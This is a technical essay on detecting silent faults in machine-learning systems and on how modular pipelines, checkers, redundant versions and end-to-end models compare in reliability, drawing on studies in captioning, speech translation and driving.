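Comparing numerical outputs across programs or chips can reveal a fault that a patch was hiding, but correct programs also differ slightly because of rounding. Gu and colleagues separate the two with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $X_T$ is the output of one component in the program under test, $X_R$ is the output of the same component in a trusted program, and $Y_R$ is the trusted program's output at higher numerical precision. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If rounding moves the trusted output by 0.02 and the tested output is off by 0.03, the ratio is 1.5, which could be chance. An error of 0.40 gives a ratio of 20. The tool looks for the earliest component at which the ratio rises and stays high. On its first attempt, it identified the cause of 80% of the errors in a benchmark,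 at about $30 per case. It searches only the model's code and the GPU routines, so it would not find a request sent to the wrong server.

Any error threshold lets some small faults through. The test used by Wen and colleagues raises an alarm when the error in a group of gradients exceeds four times the measured noise. Runs without a known defect reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and defective runs that failed the test reached at least 4.35. The second figure leaves out any defective run that passed, so the gap doesn't show how many defects the test misses.

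Comparing chips also misses faults that both chips share. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, and comparing a CPU with a GPU would have missed 96% of them. For example, a function that wrongly changes a global setting does so on both. Earlier tools had probably already found many of the bugs that this comparison can catch, so the 96% figure may overstate how much it misses. An independent program is a better reference, but one isn't always available. Amazon's system could not judge the layers of one new DeepSeek model because nobody had yet released a suitable implementation.

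### Why small regressions escape

Even a good test can miss a fault that affects few requests. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that normally pass a test and $f$ the share of requests that a fault touches. If every affected answer fails, the new pass rate is $p_2 = p_1(1-f)$. The two rates differ by $p_1 f$. The formula for the size of the repair experiment, again with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, then gives the number of separate test items that each version needs:

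$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 f)^2}$$

Suppose 90% of answers normally pass a test, and a fault makes every answer it affects fail. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic first misrouted, the pass rate falls to 89.28%, and detecting the drop takes about 28,000 items for each version. At 16%, the later peak, the pass rate falls to 75.6%, and detection takes only about 100 items. The fault is 20 times rarer at the lower rate but takes about 270 times as many items to detect, because the required number grows roughly with the square of the rarity. If the fault caused half as many failures at the lower rate, because the model recovered from some of its mistakes, the test would need about 111,000 items for each version.

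Giving both versions the same items reduces the number, because an item that is too hard for both no longer adds noise. Let $b$ be the share of items that only the old version passes and $c$ the share that only the new version passes. The number of items is then roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(b + c)}{(b - c)^2}$$

| Requests affected | Different items for each version | Same items, no other changes | Same items, 2% also change each way by chance |
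|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 28,000 | 1,100 | 7,100 |
| 16% | 100 | 55 | 70 |

The more alike the versions are, the fewer items the test needs. If their successes were unrelated, the rarer fault would again require about 28,000 items. Saberidokht reports that more than half of the outputs at Airbnb were identical across the versions compared, so a real test could need far fewer.

Slices help for the same reason. If the 0.8% all fall within a type of request that makes up 4% of traffic, the fault affects 20% of that slice, and about 70 items per version from the slice are enough to detect it. But a team that checks 20 slices at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the overall risk near 5% requires a stricter limit, which raises the number of items needed per version to about 130.

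A test can't reveal a fault in a part of the system that it bypasses, however many items it includes. A test that sent questions straight to the right server would never have detected Anthropic's misrouting. Anthropic hopes to catch this kind of fault by running tests continuously on its live systems. Before each release, Airbnb sends a small set of inputs, including rare languages and cases from past incidents, through its entire live path. This can catch faults such as a preparation step that cuts off a field the model needs. Continuous tests still miss kinds of request that they don't include.

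### Faults in the evaluation

The test itself may be wrong. Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for a measurement that looks normal while the system is failing. Of the 36 public incidents in the paper, five were failures of the evaluation itself, and these went unnoticed for a median of 720 hours, compared with two hours for four infrastructure failures. The samples are tiny, and Bajaj chose and labelled the incidents, mostly from cases with documented harm. Bajaj also cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

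Many teams now use one language model to grade another. Girme, Miller and colleagues point out in *Eval-driven development* that this can fail in its own ways. Saberidokht reports that the same judge's scores on the same data vary by about 1% between runs, while the real differences between versions are only 1–3%. When Airbnb's software regenerated its reference answers, about three-quarters of them changed.

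If the judge becomes stricter about every answer, a larger sample only measures that shift more precisely. Airbnb therefore saves each reference answer and grade, and reuses them whenever the input is identical. This makes comparisons repeatable, but if a saved grade is wrong, the system repeats the mistake. Airbnb also checks whether a result holds with a different judge.

A team can test its checks more directly by inserting faults on purpose. When one of its limits might hide a fault, Amazon's system inserts that fault into a copy of the data and passes the check only if it detects the fault. If a comparison cannot finish, the system reports the result as inconclusive, never as a pass. In the forged-scan experiment, a bug turned every comparison into a tie, and a deliberately bad proposal would probably have exposed it. Before removing a patch, a team can cause the failure the patch is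 meant to prevent and see whether its tests detect it.

### When to leave a workaround in place

All this work may cost more than the workaround does. Suppose a workaround has $T$ months left before the team replaces the component. Let $m$ be its monthly upkeep and $h$ the harm it is likely to cause each month. Let $R$ be the cost of the repair and its tests, $q$ the chance that removal exposes another fault, and $L$ the cost of that fault. Removal is worthwhile if

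$$T(m + h) > R + qL$$

If upkeep of a patch takes the equivalent of two hours of work a month and its expected harm is equivalent to one more, keeping it for a year amounts to 36 hours. If the repair takes 60 hours and has a 10% chance of exposing a fault equivalent to 300 hours of work, removing the patch amounts to 90 hours on average. The team should keep the patch if it will replace the component within a year, because the repair is justified only if the component will be used for more than 30 months. But if the expected harm is 10 hours a month, keeping the patch for the year amounts to 144 hours, and the team should remove it.

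The repair often takes the most work. Wen and colleagues cite a company's training platform where failures that users could not resolve themselves took 34.7 hours on average just to diagnose. Tools such as the one Gu and colleagues built may greatly reduce the effort of diagnosis, but someone still has to write and test the repair. If the fault is in another organisation's library, the team may have to keep its workaround until that organisation fixes it.

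The harm is harder to estimate because a silent failure leaves little evidence. A team could easily set $h$ to zero because nobody has complained. The inequality is therefore a better guide for a patch that affects the wording of a summary than for one that affects a credit decision. Bajaj suggests a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests for decisions like credit, with serious failures counting more. Even without that weighting, a team would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no failures to be 95% confident that it was within the limit.

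A team that expects to need a workaround only briefly may also be wrong. OpenAI could reasonably expect a later model to make its goblin line unnecessary, but temporary fixes often last longer than planned. Half of the admitted shortcuts in the machine-learning projects that Selvanayagam and colleagues studied survived for more than 401 days. If the team keeps a workaround, it should repeat the test with and without the workaround whenever something upstream changes, because an upstream improvement can cause a previously harmless workaround to create a fault.

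## What dividing a system into modules can and cannot guarantee

Teams could skip much of this testing if a change to one part of a system never affected the others. Programmers have tried to achieve this for decades by dividing programs into modules.

### What a module should hide

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) lists three benefits that programmers expected from modules. Separate groups could write them with little communication, one module could change drastically without requiring changes to the others, and people could study the system one module at a time. A 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes adds that engineers can test each module by itself and trace a fault to the module responsible.

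These benefits depend on where the programmer draws the boundaries between modules. Parnas gives the example of a program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The usual design makes each step a module: input, rotation, sorting and output. But these modules all read the same tables in memory, so a programmer who wants to store the text differently has to change every one of them. Parnas recommends that each module hide one design decision. For example, only one module contains the details of how the lines are stored, and the others get any letter they need through it. A change in storage then affects only that module.

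Machine-learning pipelines mostly follow the design that Parnas warned against, with one module for each step from data collection to serving. On the property website, every step relies on floor areas being in square metres, so the supplier's switch to square feet caused damage several steps later. If one module had held all the floor areas and supplied them in a stated unit, only that module would have needed repair.

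But it could not have hidden the estate agents' switch to laser measures, which changed the model's weights but not the units. A learned model depends on how accurate its inputs are and how often each value occurs, and interfaces rarely specify either.

### Parts without a specification

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts learned systems with a program that prepares tax returns. One part calculates income, another calculates deductions and a third writes the return. Tax rules determine what each part should produce, so if a return is wrong, engineers can check whether each part produced the right output for its input and find the one at fault. Fixing one bug might still make a return worse if a second bug had been cancelling it out, but engineers could then use the rules to find the second bug.

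Learned parts have no specification that guarantees their output, only an average accuracy, and the accuracies of the parts don't determine the accuracy of the system. Suppose two parts run in sequence and each is right 90% of the time when tested separately. If any error makes the final result wrong, the system is right 80% of the time when the parts fail on different inputs and 90% when they fail on the same ones. If the second part can correct some of the first part's errors, the system may do better still.

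Kästner and colleagues point out, against their own argument, that ordinary software often has weak specifications too. They describe two plugins for the blogging program WordPress that each work correctly alone. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the second plugin runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a face, and the forecast never appears. In a house with automatic heating, fans and windows, devices that each work properly can still counteract one another because they all affect the same air.

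Programmers cope with such interactions by testing the whole system, restricting what each part can change, and choosing rules in advance for resolving conflicts. For example, if several components of a self-driving car suggest different speeds, the car can use the lowest. These methods also work for learned parts, so modules are still worth using when specifications are missing. But a programmer can usually write down a missing specification once a dispute arises, whereas nobody can write one that defines the value of a house. Modules were also supposed to give programmers confidence in a system from testing each part alone, and having to test the whole system gives up part of that benefit.

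### Simulated repairs to a captioning system

Much of this argument rests on an experiment reported in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017). They studied a system that captions photographs using three learned parts. A detector selects words that seem to fit the image from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each a confidence score. A language model, which never receives the image, turns the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker compares the sentences with the image and chooses one.

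It was often unclear which part of the system caused a bad caption. One caption put a blender on top of a cake, although the photograph contained no blender. The detector had wrongly listed "blender", but with a confidence of only 0.57. The language model had produced an odd sentence but ranked it 108th, and the reranker then selected that sentence as the caption.

To find out which part was most worth improving, the researchers paid online workers to simulate repairs to each part on 1,000 images. The workers corrected the detector's list of objects and activities. They marked the language model's clumsy or nonsensical sentences, which the researchers then removed. They also picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each repair, the researchers ran the rest of the system as before, and workers rated the new captions.

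| Simulated repair | Satisfactory captions | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +20% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | +3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +27% |
| All three parts | 86.9% | +50% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker. Without the experiment, they would probably have worked on the wrong part. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850, far less than building three better models.

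With the activities corrected, the score fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop is only seven captions and could be chance, but a perfect list of activities should have raised the score. It did not, partly because the language model could not always use the corrected words and sometimes produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

The ranking of the three parts is less certain than it appears in the table. Workers both chose the reranker's captions and rated them, so this repair aimed directly at what the test measured. The language model's repair could only remove bad sentences, not add good ones, so a better language model might help by more than 3%. All the repairs were also close to perfect, which a real new model would not be. Even with all the repairs, 13% of captions were unsatisfactory. In one case, the photograph showed a guitar, but the detector's vocabulary did not include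 the word.

Modules had an advantage here because people could read and correct the words and sentences that passed between them. A single network that goes straight from image to caption has no list of words to correct, so the designers could not have run the same experiment on it.

### Why the teddy bear's caption got worse

One photograph in the study showed a teddy bear wearing glasses on a keyboard. The detector listed "computer", although there was no computer in the picture, and the system wrote that a teddy bear was sitting on top of a computer. Workers then removed "computer" from the list, and the remaining words all received full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear.

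Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues suggest that this happened because "glasses" received more emphasis than before, when the detector had given the word a confidence of only 0.63. The language model already had this weakness, but the detector's uncertainty had kept it from affecting the caption.

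Retraining the language model after the correction might have solved this problem, but nobody did it. That makes the problem simpler than the self-defeating improvements that Wu and colleagues studied.

### Twenty steps in a row

Dividing a task into more steps also creates more places where it can fail. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, failures are independent and every step has to succeed, then the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. Twenty steps at 99% give $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a system can complete with a given chance of success $s$:

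$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing a task falls to one half at about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to one half at about 693 steps, so a small improvement in the reliability of each step allows a much longer task.

A team can also add a checker after each step. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives the new probability that a step ends correctly:

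$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1-p)\,cr$$

Here $c$ is the share of errors the checker catches, and $r$ is the share of caught errors it repairs. The checker also wrongly flags a share $f$ of correct steps and spoils a share $b$ of those steps while trying to repair them.

| Checker | One step succeeds | Twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 82% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 99.8% | 96% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, spoils 0.2% of correct steps | 99.6% | 92% |
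| Repairs 80% of errors, spoils 1% of correct steps | 98.8% | 79% |

The last checker does more harm than good, because there are 99 correct steps to spoil for every error to repair.

Real checkers may repair much less than 80%. Dastidar measured one in a spreadsheet agent made by the company Leni. The checker recalculates the finished spreadsheet and compares the result with the instructions. It caught about 20% of the failed tasks and repaired about 75% of those, or 15% of all failures. Those rates are for whole tasks, but if they applied to each of the 20 steps, the checker would raise the chance of success only from 82% to 84%. On 400 test tasks, it repaired six when a small model trained for the job did the comparing, and two when the model that had edited the spreadsheet did it. These counts are very small, and they come from a company testing its own product.

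The simple formula can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic if errors cluster on a few difficult inputs. Suppose each step in a chain of 20 fails 20% of the time on the same 5% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each step then has an average success rate of 99%, for which the formula gives the chain a success rate of 82%, but the chain actually succeeds about 95% of the time. The formula also leaves out recovery, such as when a reranker rejects a sentence about an object that is not there.

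Assuming that errors are independent is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. The models were nearly perfect on the first step, but their accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes they included, the worse the models did on later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

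### Two parts that can fail together

Engineers can also use a second part as a backup. If each part fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, both fail with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two parts each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail together about 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times as often. Correlation therefore makes a backup less reliable, although it can make a chain, in which every part must work, more reliable. A system with a backup also needs a way to choose between the two parts' outputs when they disagree, so designers often use three parts and take a majority vote.

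In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

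Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that there would have been about 127 shared failures if the versions had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. The researchers had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and they doubt that its wording caused the shared faults. They suspect that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder.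 They warn that their result comes from a single small program and does not prove that N-version programming is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

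Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single program would have failed about 173 times on average.

### Language models that share mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using one model to grade another's answers is therefore risky, because the grader will mark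 a shared mistake as correct. In the study, graders overrated models weaker than themselves.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models could agree on them without having much else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing each pair of models' agreement with that of other models on the same question. Among 38 models, agreement on wrong answers was still higher than chance. To find a way to choose models that fail differently, they compressed two models' answers to open-ended questions together, like a computer file, and measured how many patterns the answers shared. The excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar ones. A team could use such a measure to choose a backup model, but this would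 not make the models' failures independent.

A majority vote among models can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the group knew the answers, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one about 98.7% of the time.

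Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a small benefit from voting among programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They used 12 models to write solutions to 224 problems and discarded solutions that failed basic tests. The chance of a completely correct solution rose from 88% for one program to 91% for a vote of five, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Using different programming languages or prompts made much less difference than using different models. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest number a program has to handle, where a backup would be most useful.

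Some designers still assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that calls one model repeatedly and takes a vote. Its basic calculation treats the errors of separate calls as independent because each call uses a different random seed. The paper also analyses the case where errors are not independent, which is more realistic given the results of Nogueira and colleagues.

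Repeated checking runs into the same problem. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a system that returns an answer only if it passes $k$ checks in a row. If a share $p_0$ of answers are right at the start, the checks never reject a right answer, and a share $m_k$ of wrong answers pass all $k$ checks, then the share of returned answers that are right is

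$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}$$

Suppose half the answers are right at the start and each check lets through 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, 0.24% of wrong answers pass five checks, and 99.8% of the returned answers are right. If the correlation between checks is 0.3, under Han's model 4.9% of wrong answers pass all five, and 95.3% of the returned answers are right. The first check removes the easy errors, so the errors left for later checks are mostly ones that this kind of checker tends to miss. If the checker can never detect 10% of the wrong answers, no number of checks will raise the share of returned answers that are right above 91%.

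Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it suggests that a team with one good check should add a different kind of check instead of repeating the first. For example, after a language model has read a program's code, the team could run the program on test inputs.

### Modules inside one network

A single network can also have modular structure. The most common example is a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The experts usually train together and have no stated interfaces, so an engineer cannot test one alone or replace it with a better one. They are not modules in Parnas's sense and offer none of the benefits he listed, though the structure might still make a network more robust.

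Some early evidence suggests that modularity makes neural networks more robust. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) finds that mixtures of experts make smaller errors on noisy inputs than ordinary networks with the same total number of weights, because inactive experts cannot pass on noise. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), only a network with modular connections still worked well far outside the range of its training data, but the task was small and artificial. It is less clear how robust mixtures of experts are to deliberate attacks. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that few studies have examined this and that earlier methods made mixtures more robust but reduced their normal accuracy.

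*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) tests a design closer to real modules. Its experts are trained separately and then fixed, while a gate learns how to combine them. On synthetic data, the gate had lower error than single models trained on fixed mixtures of the same tasks. Where two tasks contributed about equally, it did better even than models trained on the exact test mixture. According to the paper, a fair comparison is difficult because the gated system may have more weights in total, which favours it, but it can only combine what its experts already produce, while a single model can adjust all of its weights to the task.

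## Pipelines and single models compared in speech translation and driving

An end-to-end model is a single model trained to go from raw input to final output. Comparing one with a pipeline raises a similar problem, because the two systems usually differ in much more than their design. Researchers have studied this comparison most closely in speech translation and self-driving cars.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

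A fair comparison holds training data, model size, amount of computation and test conditions equal. Training data is the hardest to equalize. A translation pipeline can train on recordings with transcripts and, separately, on texts with translations, while an end-to-end translator needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarcer. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared the two designs using the same components and the same data. The end-to-end model did better with the full dataset but not with parts of it, so which design does better can depend on the amount of training data.

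If one system has a better language model, a test may measure the language model instead of the design. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, avoided this by giving each pipeline the same language model as the end-to-end system it was compared with. On commonsense questions, Ultravox, a model that takes in speech directly, had an agreement of 0.65 with a pipeline that used a different language model and 0.78 with one that used the same language model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

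A system with better average quality can still be less reliable on unusual inputs. Billa also tested how accurately systems judged whether spoken sentences were positive or negative. On clean recordings, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which takes in audio directly, was 2.0 percentage points more accurate than a pipeline. When Billa added a babble of voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini was 5.6 points less accurate than the pipeline. Gemini would be more accurate on average if fewer than about 26% of recordings were that noisy and the rest were clean, but a company whose customers often call from the street might prefer the pipeline.

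### Two ways to translate speech

In a speech translation pipeline, a recogniser transcribes the audio and a second model translates the transcript. Researchers call this a cascade, but it differs from a correction cascade, in which the second model corrects the first. A direct model converts the audio into arrays of numbers and generates the translation from them, without a transcript. The newest direct models, called SpeechLLMs, attach an audio component to a large language model so they can use what the language model learned from text.

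The transcript is a simple interface, so engineers can replace the recogniser or the translator separately. But it leaves out tone of voice, and the translator cannot use the recording to check a doubtful word. The translator may also have been trained only on clean text, while the transcripts it receives contain errors. *PiDA* (2026), a paper on Vietnamese speech, describes this mismatch, which is a form of training-serving skew. Engineers can reduce it by adding errors to the training text, but these have to resemble the recogniser's real errors, which in Vietnamese come mostly from similar sounds.

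At first, direct models did much worse than pipelines. In *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) track the gap in a yearly competition, using a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. In English-to-German translation, the best pipeline led by 7.4 points in 2018 and 1.6 in 2019. In 2020 it led by 1.0 point when the organisers divided the recordings into segments, but trailed by 0.24 when the teams divided them.

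Earlier studies had disagreed about whether pipelines or direct models translate speech better. Bentivogli and colleagues attribute this to unequal effort in tuning the systems, scores based on a single human translation, and rules that limited pipelines to unrealistically small training sets. They built strong systems of both designs and hired professional translators to correct the German, Spanish and Italian output for 550 segments of TED talks per language. The pipeline's output needed 28.7 corrections per 100 words in German, 30.0 in Spanish and 25.7 in Italian, while the direct model's needed 30.2, 28.2 and 26.1. Only the Spanish difference was statistically significant.

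The averages were similar, but the two systems often differed widely on individual segments. In German, the pipeline was clearly better on 240 segments, where its output needed about 16 corrections per 100 words, compared with 41 for the direct model. The direct model was clearly better on 191 others, with 18 corrections compared with the pipeline's 45. Some of this difference could come from the translators, since a different person corrected each system's version of a segment. Still, the two systems seem to have failed on different inputs, which would make one useful as a backup for the other.

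### Twenty-two systems on the same tests

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison of newer models. It tested six SpeechLLMs, four specialised speech models and 12 pipelines, made by pairing each of those speech models with each of three language models. The tests covered 13 language pairs, all from or into English, and nine conditions, such as accents, background noise and long recordings. Another model scored most of the translations out of 100. When two systems differ by two points, people agree with this scorer on which is better about 90% of the time, according to earlier research the paper cites.

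The researchers conclude that pipelines are the most reliable overall. When translating from English on FLEURS, a set of general sentences, the 12 pipelines scored between 91.7 and 93.6, while the SpeechLLMs ranged from 71.0 to 94.7. The two best SpeechLLMs, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, beat every pipeline on this test. The pipelines' scores were consistent partly because all 12 were built from the same seven components.

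Papi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Omni with pipelines that use Qwen3, the same family of language model. The table shows two of these pipelines, one with Whisper as the recogniser and one with Seamless.

| Test | Qwen3-Omni (direct) | Whisper + Qwen3 | Seamless + Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentences, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| General sentences, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
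| Volunteers' recordings, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Volunteers' recordings, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| YouTube clips, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 35.8 |

The direct model beat the Whisper pipeline on every test, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. This comparison is the study's best evidence for the direct design, but it holds only the language model roughly equal. Qwen3-Omni had extra training to connect speech with text, while the pipelines used ready-made parts. On the YouTube clips, changing the recogniser changed the score by 29 points, while the direct model beat the better pipeline by only 1.3. A team with a poor pipeline might therefore gain more by replacing its recogniser than by switching to a direct model.

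Computing time and memory use also depended more on the models than on whether the system was a pipeline or a single model. Qwen3-Omni and the pipelines with the largest language model, Aya, took 27 to 34 times as long as the specialised speech models. Voxtral was up to 33 times faster than these large systems but needed up to 52 gigabytes more memory than the small speech models and the lighter pipelines.

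Two SpeechLLMs lost more than 90% of their score when they translated whole talks instead of single sentences. Pipelines with the recognisers Canary or OWSM lost almost nothing. The same was true of Voxtral, a direct model that processes the audio in pieces but gives its language model all of them together. A direct model can therefore handle long recordings, but a team cannot assume that a particular one will.

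Other recent results vary with the languages and systems tested. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that pipelines performed best in the previous year's competition for translating speech while the speaker is still talking. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) found that pipelines led open models by a wide margin on speech with hesitations and false starts, although some of them received human transcripts, which a real pipeline would not have. Commercial systems scored highest overall. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that the best direct model and Gemini 3.1 both beat the pipeline on Nigerian languages.

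### Why two noise tests disagree

Papi and colleagues added babble and other background noise to FLEURS recordings. Babble lowered every system's score by at least 38%, but all but one of the SpeechLLMs were at least as robust as the pipelines. The researchers inspected the output and found that under noise, the pipelines' recognisers often produced text that was not in the speech. The language model had no access to the recording, so it translated the false text or made it worse.

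Billa found that noise degraded pipelines less than direct models. With babble as loud as the speaker, the strongest pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points across the tasks, while direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of them. Both studies took their babble from the same collection of recordings, used Whisper in their pipelines, and included the direct models Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in their results.

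The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Billa's systems had to choose a topic, a sentiment or an answer from a short list, which is often possible even if a few words are missing. Replacing Whisper with a much smaller version lowered the pipeline's accuracy on clean speech by at most 0.7 points. A translation system needs nearly every word, so an invented phrase does more damage. Billa's recordings for the short-list tasks also used synthetic voices, which may be easier to recognise than real speakers. Neither study's ranking will necessarily apply elsewhere, so a team should test with noisy speech on its own task.

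### Misheard words and missing words

Pipelines are especially prone to turning a misrecognised word into a fluent but wrong sentence. When one speaker in the TED talks stumbled over "the Egyptian government", the recogniser output "eruptive". The pipeline's German translation referred to an eruptive government, while the direct model translated the phrase correctly. Direct models also make this kind of error, and one translated "big, scary guys" into Spanish as the boys of "Big Kerry", a phrase the pipeline got right. Bentivogli and colleagues found significantly fewer such errors in the direct systems, particularly when the recording was poor or several people spoke at once.

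Rare names can cause errors at any interface between components. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) describes a pipeline that translated German speech into English text and then read the text aloud. The first part wrote the city name "Mogadischu" as "UgoDIShu", and the second part split this into four words, which made the name unintelligible. A direct speech-to-speech model mostly copied the sound of the name, so listeners could recognise it, but its translation quality was lower than the pipeline's on average.

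Direct models may leave out more than pipelines do. Papi and colleagues had native speakers mark the errors three systems made on 480 items. The pipeline omitted something six times and Voxtral, a direct model, ten times, but these counts are too small to settle the matter. Voxtral also translated a phrase too vaguely nine times, compared with four for the pipeline. Both of these systems use a language model, and both added unsupported detail more often (14 times for the pipeline and 12 for Voxtral) than the specialised speech model (seven times). Plain mistranslations were the most common error in all three systems.

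If a pipeline and a direct model use the same language model, many of their errors are unrelated to speech. When Ultravox and its matching pipeline both chose the wrong topic for a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of these cases the transcript was correct. A team that wants a backup for a pipeline should therefore choose a direct model with a different language model.

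A pipeline is easiest to justify when good recognisers and translators already exist for the languages and people need to check the results. In court, for example, someone could compare the transcript with the recording to see whether a mistake came from the recogniser or the translator.

The case for direct models is strongest where speech recognisers are poor or where tone changes the meaning. Billa found that Gemini detected sarcasm in television dialogue 68.1% of the time, against 60.0% for the strongest pipeline. Not all direct models have this advantage yet. Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio did worse than the pipeline on the same test, and most SpeechLLMs in the larger study translated emotional speech less reliably than pipelines did.

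### From camera images to a planned path

A traditional self-driving system has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. Perception finds the cars, people and lanes around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where those cars and people will go, and planning chooses a path and speed. A controller then turns the plan into steering and braking. The interfaces between these parts might be lists of objects, each with a position, speed and expected path.

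Such a list can leave out something the planner needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the interfaces as brittle and end-to-end driving as a response. In an end-to-end system, training adjusts all the parts to improve the final plan. For example, if the disparity model that improved on average but made car detection worse were trained this way, it could learn which distances matter for driving.

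According to the survey, an "end-to-end" system can still have internal structure. UniAD, an influential research model, contains learned parts for tracking, mapping and forecasting. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), such parts exchange dense features, large arrays of numbers that preserve more of the scene than a list of objects. Engineers cannot easily read these arrays or replace one part without retraining the others.

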